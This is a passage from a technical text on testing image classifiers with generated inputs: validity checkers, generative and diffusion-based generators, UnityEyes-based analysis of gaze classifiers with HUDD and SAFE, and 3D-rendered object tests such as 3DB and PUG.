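Showing every image to two people is expensive, so researchers have built automated validators, programs that accept or reject a generated image. Riccio and Tonella compared the decisions of two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with the human verdicts. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. A VAE usually rebuilds an image less accurately if it doesn't resemble the training data, so the validators treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is invalid.

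SelfOracle and DAIV set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error on the training images and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve, to the results. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, 0.01% in this study, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that this share of the fitted curve lies above it. DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value, and DAIV computes a fidelity score from both. To set its threshold, DAIV also needs images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing for MNIST, and it picks the value that best separates them from images inside the domain.

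These methods failed almost completely on DeepJanus's house numbers. DAIV rejected all 76 images on which people had agreed, including the 46 they had accepted. SelfOracle rejected 75, and the one it accepted was an image that people had judged invalid. Both VAEs had been trained on colour photographs and reconstructed black-and-white contours poorly. The validators measure resemblance to the training data, and in that sense they were right to reject these images, which are unlike anything in SVHN. But validity is defined by whether a person can recognise the content.

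The validators made the opposite error on ImageNet, where both accepted all 80 images. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns many small features, such as edges and textures, from which it can rebuild almost any picture. Some of Sinvad's images arranged such features in ways that meant nothing to people. The workers agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images and judged that four of those showed no real object. DAIV also lacked a threshold that separated ImageNet well from its outside set, photographs of celebrities' faces, because the two share many small features.

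Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases on average, which they call a good match. But so few of the images were invalid that a rule accepting every image would have agreed with people in about 88% of cases, averaged in the same way. Of the 95 images that the assessors judged invalid, SelfOracle rejected only 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected nearly every image in that group.

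SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore MNIST images that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. The false rejections occurred because DeepXplore leaves traces in the background, which is completely black in real MNIST images. The false acceptances may come from DeepXplore's brightness changes, which turned some digits into almost uniformly black or white pictures. A VAE trained on MNIST should easily rebuild a nearly black picture.

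### Learning validity from human verdicts

DeepNaqqal, a validator from 2026, is trained directly on human judgements. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues built it from VGG16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, by replacing the output layer with one that returns "valid" or "invalid" and training only that new layer. The training images were misclassified pictures from the same five generators, labelled with the verdicts people gave in the 2022 study. Because 80 ImageNet pictures were too few, they generated 480 new ones and recruited 96 more assessors.

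Invalid images were scarce, so DeepNaqqal also trains on slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassifies it, because DeepNaqqal is later used to check misclassified images.

Maryam and colleagues held back 30% of the images for testing and compared DeepNaqqal with six other validators. Four of the six were new: DeepSVDD and three language models that accept images. DeepSVDD, a distance-based method, maps normal images into a small sphere in a network's feature space and rejects any image that falls outside it. The language models were each given a written definition of validity but no examples. The figures show how often, in percent, each validator agreed with people.

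| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 |

The language models did worst on the small digit images, which Maryam and colleagues suspect are rare in the models' training data. People had accepted all of DLFuzz's MNIST digits as valid, but GPT-5.1, released in 2025, agreed on only 26% of them. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the models do worse, because they tended to repeat those labels.

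DeepNaqqal has the highest score on all three datasets. A rule that accepts every image would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. DeepNaqqal is the only validator in the table that beats this rule on either dataset, by roughly two points on MNIST and five on SVHN.

They shrink further when DeepNaqqal is tested on a generator that was absent from its training. Across the five generators, it averaged 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, about the same as accepting everything. On ImageNet it averaged 92.9%, while DAIV reached 93.9%. However, some of what DeepNaqqal learned from the other generators did carry over to DeepJanus's house numbers, many of which are invalid. It scored 73.7% on them, compared with 60.5% for accepting everything. On DLFuzz's house numbers, nearly all of which are valid, it rejected too many and scored 84.9%, compared with 95.9% for accepting everything.

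A tester who uses one generator can get better results by labelling some of its images and training on them. When Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal only on DeepJanus's house numbers, it agreed with people on 94.4% of the remaining ones. Training took only about fifty labelled images, but the test set was even smaller.

Even a perfect validator of this type would not detect that a valid image's label has changed. On SVHN, changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. Across the five generators, people judged an average of 81% of the images valid, but only 38% of those had kept their label.

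### Generators that learn from photographs

A generative network needs no hand-made model, which helps with subjects such as pizza that are hard to model by hand. Each tool in the 2022 study had its own search method and its own way of making images, so the results do not isolate the effect of the generative network. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same evolutionary search with three kinds of network: VAEs, GANs (in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to detect generated images) and Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt.

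Each network supplied 100 starting images per task. The search took the images that the classifier labelled correctly and changed their latent vectors, keeping every number within the range observed beforehand. Besides MNIST and SVHN, the tasks were CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of animals and vehicles) and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizza. Altogether, 364 people judged the resulting images, with two people judging each image.

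The table gives results for the larger of two step sizes. The three numbers in each cell are the counts of misclassified images, of those that people judged valid, and of those that also kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
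| Teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

For pizza, the diffusion model produced 63 usable tests from 100 starting images. This is a strong argument for the generative approach, because nobody had managed to write an input model for that domain. On handwritten digits, the best generative model produced 42 usable tests, about half as many as DeepJanus did in the 2022 study. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and starting images differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good input model is worth using where one exists. All three networks did badly on house numbers. Smaller steps raised the diffusion model's total from 4 to 15, still no more than the GAN produced with larger steps.

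Training the GAN for ImageNet took 15 days on one graphics card, whereas adapting the ready-made diffusion model to pizza and teddy bears took half an hour. The GAN was faster at generating images, taking 0.02 seconds for an ImageNet picture compared with about 2 seconds for the diffusion model. The search renders 25 candidates in each round and needed 12.5 rounds on average to find a misclassified pizza, so finding each one with the diffusion model took roughly ten minutes.

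The labels are also less reliable than those from a simulated scene. The VAE starts from a real image and reuses its label, the GAN receives the class as an input, and the diffusion model receives it in the prompt. These methods make the intended label likely but do not guarantee it after the search has altered the latent vector. The diffusion model's prompt specified a teddy bear, but the judges thought only 46 of the 82 valid images still showed one.

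The other weakness is limited control over the generated images. A limit on the 73rd number of a latent vector has no plain meaning, unlike the 40-pixel minimum for the van in the car park. Maryam and colleagues point out that such constraints are harder to interpret than the preconditions of ordinary software.

Mimicry, the StyleGAN tool by Weißl and colleagues, recovers some control by targeting confusion between two particular classes. It finds the class that the classifier ranks second for an image, generates an example of that class, and blends the latent vectors of the two images layer by layer until the classifier scores both classes about equally. If the classifier ranks 6 second for an image of a 5, Mimicry searches for images between a 5 and a 6.

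People recognised at least one of the offered classes in 96.5% of Mimicry's MNIST images and 86.5% of its house numbers (SVHN), more than for DeepJanus or Sinvad. Mimicry's images kept their original label less often than DeepJanus's, at 46% compared with 69% on MNIST and 24% compared with 33% on SVHN. This is partly because Mimicry is designed to find ambiguous images. But such images are poor tests of correctness, because people may not agree on the right answer. On ten animal classes from ImageNet, Mimicry's images scored 71% for validity, but only 25% for showing either of the two classes Mimicry was blending.

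Merabishvili and colleagues found that moving latent vectors towards their average helped with CIFAR-10 as well as with digits. At the same 40% setting, the share of images that people found plausible rose from 52% to 68%, while the average perceptual distance between the images fell from 0.424 to 0.383.

Diffusion models produce more convincing images than older generators but are harder to control. HyNeA, the method in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, adds an auxiliary network to a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. It generates an image from random noise, runs the network under test on it, and adjusts the auxiliary network until the network under test gives the wrong answer the tester wants. It repeats this training for every test image, so it needs no collection of example failures. The paper reports 20 to 100% more relevant failures than rival generators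 at a similar running time, and people rated the images up to 90% more realistic.

With HyNeA, the tester specifies the classifier's output rather than the scene. The tester can request an image of a van that the classifier will mistake for a truck, but cannot set the van's angle or the position of the sun. The tester can then guess from the finished image which of these caused the error. HyNeA is also meant to preserve the correct label, but an image generated from noise has no record of what it depicts, so someone still has to check that it shows a van.

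## Eye images made with Unity: testing gaze and drowsiness classifiers

UnityEyes is a simulator that draws close-up pictures of a human eye and saves a file of settings with each one. The file records what the picture shows, a record that images generated from noise lack. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2016) introduced UnityEyes in *Learning an Appearance-Based Gaze Estimator from One Million Synthesised Images* as a source of training pictures for gaze estimators, programs that work out where a person is looking. Software engineers later used it to test networks that monitor car drivers, and found that some of the errors they collected came from the simulator.

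### How UnityEyes draws an eye

The faces come from 20 high-resolution head scans by a professional studio, five of them of women. A raw scan has about five million points, and a given point on one head has no counterpart on the next. Wood and colleagues therefore fitted the same coarse mesh of 229 points over every scan by hand, so that each point always marks the same spot, such as a place on the inner edge of the eyelid. Each eye region then becomes a list of 687 coordinates, and principal component analysis finds the main ways in which the 20 lists differ. A new shape follows from

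s(α) = µ + U diag(σ) α

where µ is the average shape, the columns of U are the directions of variation, σ holds the amount of variation along each direction, and α is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The first direction runs from a hooded eye to a protruding one. The formula produces endless new eyes, but only by recombining differences found among 20 people. For skin colour even that was too ambitious with so few scans, so each picture uses the complete skin texture of one scanned person.

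The eyeball is a separate mesh based on two spheres, one for the white of the eye (12 mm radius) and one for the cornea (8 mm radius). A shader simulates refraction through the cornea, which makes a real iris look distorted from the side. When the eyeball turns up or down, the eyelids move with it by amounts based on measurements of real eyelids. Panoramic photographs light the scene and appear as reflections in the eye. The group's earlier renderer took 5.26 seconds per image, or two months for a million images. UnityEyes is 200 times as fast and can render a million in about seven hours.

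According to the University of Cambridge's instructions, the user sets only the ranges for the camera and eyeball angles, and the program picks the face, iris and lighting at random. The file saved with each picture lists the gaze direction, head pose, pupil size, iris size and colour, lighting, face shape, and the outlines of the lids and iris, so the tester knows every setting afterwards.

### From a gaze angle to a class

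IEE, which supplies sensing systems to carmakers, has been developing a system that determines a driver's gaze from a camera on the instrument panel. One network locates the eyes, and a separate network for each eye sorts the gaze into eight classes: top left, top centre, top right, middle left, middle right, bottom left, bottom centre and bottom right. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) used UnityEyes to train and test a classifier of this kind in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*.

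The classes divide a circle into eight sectors of 45 degrees. Straight up is 90 degrees, and any gaze angle between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees counts as top centre. The gaze vector in the Cambridge instructions' sample file has a sideways component of −0.363 and a vertical component of 0.094. In the picture this vector lies about 14 degrees off the horizontal, so its label would be one of the two middle classes.

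The angle gives the direction in which the gaze departs from the centre, but not how far. An eye looking almost straight ahead but slightly upward gets the same label, "top centre", as an eye rolled fully upward. None of the eight classes is for a centred gaze.

A second classifier, meant to detect drowsiness, decides whether an eye is open or closed. The label depends on whether the lids are more or less than 20 pixels apart. Both classifiers use AlexNet, an older network design for image classification.

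| Classifier | Training images | Test images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, eight classes | 61,063 | 132,630 | 96.84% | 95.95% | 5,371 |
| Eye open or closed | 1,704 | 4,232 | 87.38% | 88.03% | 506 |

All these images came from UnityEyes, so the accuracies measure performance on simulated eyes. They are also weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on people not seen in training, because UnityEyes picks the faces itself and uses the same scans for training and test images. With IEE's own head simulator, the engineers kept the test face out of training, and a head-pose classifier scored 94% on training images but only 44% on test images.

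The gaze classifier's 96% accuracy could also hide a dangerous weakness. Fahmy and colleagues note that UnityEyes samples the horizontal head angle evenly across a 60-degree range, so it produces few images near either end, where the far eye may be barely visible. A classifier that failed on every image within one degree of the two ends would lose only about 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

### Sorting 5,371 errors with HUDD

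Fahmy and colleagues propose HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which groups the gaze classifier's 5,371 misclassified images by the parts of the network that led to the error. An engineer can then investigate why the classifier fails without looking through every image.

1. It computes heatmaps for each misclassified image. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the class that the network chose and works backwards. It divides the relevance of each neuron k among the neurons that feed it:

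   Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ

Here zᵢₖ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron k, which for a simple layer is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection (counting only positive weights). If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons feed it with contributions of 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. This gives one heatmap for every layer.
2. It scales the heatmaps of a layer to a common range and measures the Euclidean distance between every two images, which for the gaze classifier means 14.4 million pairs per layer.
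3. It clusters the images, starting with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. It uses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting helps little. After doing this for every layer, it keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

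HUDD sorted the gaze errors into 16 clusters and the open-or-closed errors into 14. An engineer who inspected five images per cluster would look at 80 gaze images (1.5% of the gaze errors) and 70 open-or-closed images (13.8% of the open-or-closed errors).

### Faults in the network and faults in the input model

Fahmy and colleagues describe five of the gaze clusters in detail and trace them to three different sources.

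| What the images share | Source of the errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil barely visible, face in an unlikely position | Limited control over the simulator | Improve the simulator |
| Pupil barely visible, eye closed | No class for closed eyes | Add a class |
| Gaze angle close to a class boundary (two clusters) | Too few such images in training | Retrain |
| Eye looking at the centre | No class for a centred gaze | Add a class |

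Only the boundary clusters point to a fault that more training could fix. The other clusters contain images that fit none of the network's eight classes, or images that a driver's camera would hardly ever take. The accuracy figure counts all of these as network errors.

To tell these causes apart, an engineer can start by looking at the image. If a person cannot see where the eye is looking, the image is invalid as a gaze test, however exact the angle in the settings file. If the gaze is readable, the engineer checks whether the pose could occur in a driver's seat. An impossible pose calls for narrower parameter ranges or a better simulator. If the pose is possible, the engineer checks whether the list of classes contains the correct answer, then uses the settings file to see how close the angle is to a class boundary. If the image passes these checks and the angle is well inside the correct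 class, the fault is probably in the network or its training data.

Drivers sometimes close their eyes, so discarding images of closed eyes as invalid would hide a real danger. The system needs a way to report that it cannot determine the gaze, and this requirement belongs in its specification rather than in the simulator.

Errors near class boundaries are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Eyes at 67 and 68 degrees look almost identical but fall into different classes, top left and top centre. More training images can help the classifier learn the boundary more precisely, but a one-degree error still counts as much as mistaking up for down.

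HUDD starts from misclassified images, so it cannot expose a simulator fault that causes no errors. For example, if UnityEyes made the task too easy by drawing every pupil with unrealistically high contrast, no cluster would reveal it.

### Whether the clusters match real causes

Fahmy and colleagues used the settings files to check the clusters numerically. They listed in advance the parameter values at which they expected trouble, such as the eight class boundaries and a head turned fully to one side. A cluster passed if, for one of these parameters, its images varied at most half as much as all the error-causing images did and their average lay close to a listed value. Thirteen of the 15 gaze clusters passed, as did 8 of the 14 clusters for open or closed eyes. The rule was lenient for the gaze angle, because "close" meant within a quarter of a sector (11.25 degrees) of a boundary, and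 half of all possible angles are that close.

HUDD also needs access to the inside of the network, which a carmaker that buys a finished network may not have. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering*. Their method, SAFE, passes the misclassified images through VGG16, the classifier from which DeepNaqqal was built, and reduces its output to 256 numbers per image. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then finds dense groups of any shape among the images and sets isolated images aside as noise.

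They applied SAFE to the same gaze and open-or-closed tasks with the same data sizes, and trained each classifier ten times on different splits of the images. The gaze classifier made between 4,967 and 6,290 errors per run, and the open-or-closed classifier made between 409 and 557. The median run produced 25 gaze clusters, which covered 92% of the troublesome values, compared with 71% for HUDD. SAFE's clusters again included one with centred gazes and one with unlikely face positions. For the gaze classifier, SAFE took 176 seconds to process the images, while HUDD took 3,920 seconds to compute its heatmaps.

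Both methods rely on people to recognise what the images in a cluster share. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 doctoral students, who saw 5, 10 or 15 images from a cluster and picked the common feature from a list of likely causes. With five images, 80% of the answers were right for gaze clusters and 83% for open-or-closed clusters. More images did not help significantly. Each percentage is based on only a few answers, and an engineer would have to identify the cause without a list.

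A later study, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), gives firmer evidence because its failures were deliberately created from known causes, such as poor light or a misconfigured camera. It compared 99 combinations of feature extraction and clustering on six test cases, including gaze and drowsiness detection. With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results held even for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures.

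### What retraining repaired

HUDD and SAFE can also use the clusters to select new training images that resemble those the classifier got wrong. HUDD selected 1,615 of 72,500 new UnityEyes images for the gaze classifier and 160 of 4,103 for the open-or-closed classifier. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Original | Random selection | HUDD | SAFE |
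|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, eight classes | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Eye open or closed | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |

SAFE removed about two thirds of the open-or-closed errors but only a fifth of the gaze errors. Part of the reason may be that the gaze network has no class for centred eyes, so extra pictures of them cannot teach it the right answer. The size of the original training sets probably mattered too, because adding 160 images to the 1,704 for open or closed eyes changes the training set much more than adding 1,615 to the 61,063 for gaze.

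The comparison favours HUDD and SAFE over random selection because they choose images that resemble misclassified test images, and accuracy is then measured on the same test set. A new test set would show how much of their advantage generalises. Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to look for major problems, such as a missing class, before retraining.

### Eye images that expose altered networks

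UnityEyes can also help evaluate a test set. A good test set should reveal faults in a network's training, and mutation testing checks this by introducing faults on purpose, for instance by corrupting some training labels or lowering the learning rate. In *DEEPMETIS*, Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) describe a generator that searches for images that the original network gets right but the altered one gets wrong. They applied it to handwritten digits and to UnityEyes.

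The eye network here takes a 60-by-36-pixel eye image and the head angle, and returns the gaze as two angles rather than a class. An answer counts as wrong if it is more than five degrees off, which avoids the boundary problem of the eight classes.

DeepMetis uses a search similar to that of DeepJanus, guided by two scores. The first adds up how far each of five separately trained copies of the altered network is from an error (five degrees minus the deviation). The second rewards images that differ from those already found. DeepMetis creates each new candidate by changing one setting, such as the pupil size. UnityEyes has no control for pupils, so DeepMetis has it generate about 200 eyes with the desired head and gaze angles and picks the one whose settings file is closest to the desired values. Riccio and colleagues had to generate more than a million images to learn which values most of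 the settings can take.

Training is partly random, so a single wrong answer does not prove that a test set can detect a fault. Riccio and colleagues trained the original network and each altered network 20 times, and counted a fault as detected only if the two groups differed significantly and by a clear margin on the test set. The full test set of 25,857 eye images scored 92.5% on this measure. To leave room for improvement, they cut it to 4,000 images that were poor at revealing faults, and kept ten altered networks whose faults this weak set did not fully detect.

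DeepMetis raised the average score on these ten from 29% to 68%, adding 517 images on average. Images from DeepJanus raised it only to 33%. When Riccio and colleagues left one altered network out of the search, images made for the others still exposed it in 71 of 100 runs. The weak set was deliberately poor, so the gain shows that DeepMetis can repair a bad test set of eye images but is weaker evidence that it can improve a good one.

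The paper assumes that UnityEyes draws a valid eye for any angles within the permitted ranges. Fahmy and colleagues found unlikely face positions and hidden pupils, which cast doubt on that assumption. DeepMetis keeps an image only if at least one copy of the original network predicts it correctly. This should remove many of the invalid images, but some may remain because a network can guess correctly.

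### How real the eyes look

Using the forerunner of UnityEyes, Wood and Baltrušaitis (2015) found in *Rendering of Eyes for Eye-Shape Registration and Gaze Estimation* that realistic lighting and varied eye shapes were important in training images. UnityEyes images resemble photographs closely enough to be useful. In the 2016 paper, a program that simply matched each real photograph to the most similar of a million rendered eyes and copied that eye's gaze direction gave competitive results.

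People can nevertheless tell UnityEyes pictures from real photographs. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, showed ten people a mixture of the two, and they sorted 162 of 200 correctly. The paper's method, SimGAN, trained a refiner network as in a GAN, with unlabelled photographs as the real examples. The refiner learned to make the simulated pictures look real while changing each one as little as possible, so that the gaze label would still hold. With refined pictures, the ten people were right in 517 of 1,000 cases, about what guessing would achieve.

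Training on the refined pictures also made a gaze-estimation network more accurate. Its average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees, compared with 11.2 degrees for a network trained on the original pictures. Refinement moved the centre of the pupil by about one pixel in an eye 55 pixels wide, a small shift that could still make the label wrong if the picture is close to a class boundary.

The HUDD and SAFE experiments used UnityEyes images without refinement. Fahmy and colleagues write that networks trained on simulator images tend to make errors on photographs from the field, and that testing ultimately requires real photographs too. IEE's engineers therefore use the simulator mainly to save on collecting and labelling images.

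## Everyday objects rendered in 3D: testing general-purpose classifiers

UnityEyes draws only one part of the body, but an ImageNet classifier has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object. Riccio and Tonella found no curve-based input model for such photographs, but 3D models can serve as the input model for many of the classes. A mesh describes the object itself, so software can draw it from any side, in any light and in front of any background. Testers rarely have to make meshes, because online marketplaces sell ready-made ones of buses, mugs and hammers. But each mesh represents only one example of its class, so a test with a single school bus shows only how the classifier handles that bus.

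### From a mesh to a labelled picture

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write a rendered image as R(φ), where R is the renderer and φ = {V, T, B, C, L} describes the scene. V is the list of the mesh's corner points, T the texture images that cover its surface, B the background, C the camera and L the lights. To make a picture of a mug, a tester goes through these steps:

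1. Choose a mesh of a mug, which fixes the label "coffee mug" for every picture that follows.
2. Give the surface a material, such as white glaze.
3. Set the pose. The software moves each corner v of the mesh to v′ = t + R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v. Yaw turns the object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, roll tips it sideways, and t shifts it to a new place.
4. Add a background, which can be a plain colour, a photograph or a panorama that also lights the object.
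5. Place the lights and the camera, then render.

Even when the object is fixed, its label can be debatable because ImageNet's classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "coffee mug" and "cup", so labelling a coffee mug "cup" counts as an error even where many people would accept it.

A crude mesh would make the test unfair, so Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 meshes and kept the best 30, one for each of 30 classes, mostly vehicles and street objects. They rendered each object upright from 36 ordinary viewpoints. Inception-v3, the Google classifier they tested, labelled 83.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the renderings, because the team kept only objects that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence.

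### Unity Perception and domain randomisation

Unity Perception, the add-on by Borkman and colleagues, automates most of these steps. Its Scenario component runs a series of iterations, calling a list of Randomizers in a set order in each one. One Randomizer might place the objects, another rotate them and another change their hue. Each takes its values from a sampler, which can follow a uniform distribution, a normal distribution or a curve that the user draws. The random draws are repeatable, so an engineer can recreate the exact scene that produced a strange result.

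Components called Labelers read each object's tag and convert it into the class number the network uses. The conversion table is separate from the objects, so a tester can use the same tagged mug for a network with a "coffee mug" class and for one whose closest class is "crockery".

The package supports domain randomisation, which trains a network on scenes varied far beyond what is realistic. In the grocery demonstration, the products float between two layers of random shapes covered in pictures of fruit and vegetables, under four lights of random colour and brightness. The hope is that, with enough variation, the network learns to ignore it and handles a real photograph as one more variant.

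The same settings make a poor test, because a classifier's failure on a cereal box under purple light behind a floating cone is weak evidence of how it would perform in a shop. A tester can keep the Randomizers but should take their ranges from the operational design domain. The average accuracy then depends on the samplers as well as the network, so it is hard to interpret unless the tester reports both.

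The package seems to receive little maintenance. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed 79 open issues and a last update on 8 November 2024, though Unity had not archived the code. The method doesn't depend on Unity, however. Alcorn and colleagues used the OpenGL graphics system, and later studies used Blender and Unreal Engine.

### A school bus at every angle

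Alcorn and colleagues randomly chose each object's three rotation angles from the full circle and its position from anywhere that kept its centre in the frame. They used three lighting levels and a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the images correctly. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The 3% and the earlier 83% come from the same classifier and objects, so the gap is mainly due to the choice of poses. If "upright" means at most 15 degrees of pitch and roll, only about 1.4% of the random poses leave a bus upright, even counting those in which two half-turns cancel out. The rest include buses on their noses and buses seen from directly below. Some buses are so close to the camera that little more than yellow paint would be visible, and such a picture may not be valid. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an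 object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

Some of these poses matter because buses can overturn, and a self-driving car that encounters an overturned bus must identify it at least roughly. An average over all poses doesn't show whether a classifier fails on a bus lying on its side or on one standing on its bumper. A tester could vary yaw through the full circle, limit pitch and roll to what hills and cambered roads produce, and test overturned vehicles separately.

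Small changes also caused errors. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly, Alcorn and colleagues changed one parameter at a time to a random value. The median error rate across objects was 83% for new pitch values, 81% for roll and 69% for yaw. The median smallest change in pitch that caused an error was about 8 degrees. Many of the starting poses were probably already odd, so these figures do not mean that the classifier would fail to recognise a bus in a normal pose when the road slopes by 8 degrees.

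To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, they used gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers a loss. A standard renderer supplies no gradient, so they estimated it from pairs of pictures:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

L is small when the classifier gives the chosen wrong label a high score, wᵢ is one pose parameter and h is a tiny step of 0.001. The search stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gives nine parameters and therefore 18 renderings per step. For the median pair of object and label, it reached the chosen label within 100 steps in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search.

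The paper also reports that failures transfer between networks. Two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of a shared weakness, since AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more informative because it failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

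Training AlexNet on the difficult poses helped only with the objects used in the training. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. A tester who checks the retrained classifier with the same objects would greatly overestimate how much it had improved.

### Backgrounds, animal skins and the contents of a mug

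In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool on Blender that changes backgrounds, surfaces and lighting as well as pose, and records the classifier's prediction for every combination. They tested ResNet-18 on images of meshes from 16 classes. The model correctly labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

The background strongly affected accuracy. In a test of 16 objects in 20 panoramas, average accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. Leclerc and colleagues then put the mug into 408 panoramas. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst with indoor scenes and buildings. Mugs are usually indoors, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if the classifier relied on familiar surroundings. Clutter probably explains the difference, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose.

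Some failures appeared only when certain conditions were combined. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. A test that varies only the zoom, against a single background, could easily miss this failure.

Leclerc and colleagues covered household objects in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile, to separate the effect of shape from that of surface. On images the classifier had got right with the original surface, the new skins reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%, and its answers tended to match the skin rather than the shape. A person would still call a zebra-striped teapot a teapot, so the image is valid, but it is outside the domain of nearly every product. The result is therefore more useful as evidence of what the classifier relies on than as an estimate of how often it will fail.

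The mug was a more realistic case. ResNet-18 did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee. Leclerc and colleagues therefore filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The answer stayed the same for all liquids from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Black coffee made the answer "coffee mug" more likely, while water made "bucket" more likely and milk "cup" or "pill bottle". One of them went from the idea to the finished result in less than a day, a speed that would be hard to match by photographing real mugs.

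The mug was an odd choice for such close study, though, because ResNet-18 recognised it only 13.4% of the time even on a white background in an easy pose, compared with 42% for real photographs of mugs. The gap was wider for the bowl, which it recognised in 17.5% of renderings and 84% of photographs. Either the renderings lacked something that photographs have, or these particular objects were unusual examples of their class, and we can't tell which from accuracy on renderings.

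### Eleven newer models on the same objects

*PUG* (2023) uses Unreal Engine, a game engine known for realistic images, to make fixed sets of pictures that anyone can run through a classifier. The set for ImageNet classifiers has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects from 151 classes. It averages nearly five objects per class, so its results depend less on any single object than those of the two earlier studies.

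The pictures change one factor at a time. Combining every listed background, size, texture, orientation and light level for every object would take about 6.6 billion pictures, or 210 years on one graphics card at the reported speed of one picture per second. Changing one factor at a time is faster, but it cannot reveal failures caused by a combination of factors, like the orange on the mountain.

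The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, among eleven models. The models include CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on hundreds of millions of images.

| What changes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Object yaw | 30.8 | 56.9 |
| Object pitch | 17.6 | 35.3 |
| Object roll | 15.4 | 34.2 |
| Size | 30.5 | 52.9 |
| Texture | 23.4 | 42.9 |
| Background | 20.5 | 42.0 |
| Light | 3.3 | 19.1 |
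| None (ImageNet photographs) | 62.9 | 85.8 |

As in the 2018 study, tipping an object caused more errors than turning it. *PUG* reports no statistically significant relationship between a model's score on ImageNet and its score on the rendered images. Swin ranked fourth on the photographs but first on every factor except texture. This ranking is probably the most useful result for a developer choosing between models.

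The absolute accuracies are harder to interpret. Even when only yaw changes, the best model is far less accurate than it is on photographs. The table does not include results for the same objects in a plain, standard scene, which would show how much of the drop comes from the rendering. The lighting results may also include images too dark for a person to recognise the object. All eleven models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models would need to be tested separately.

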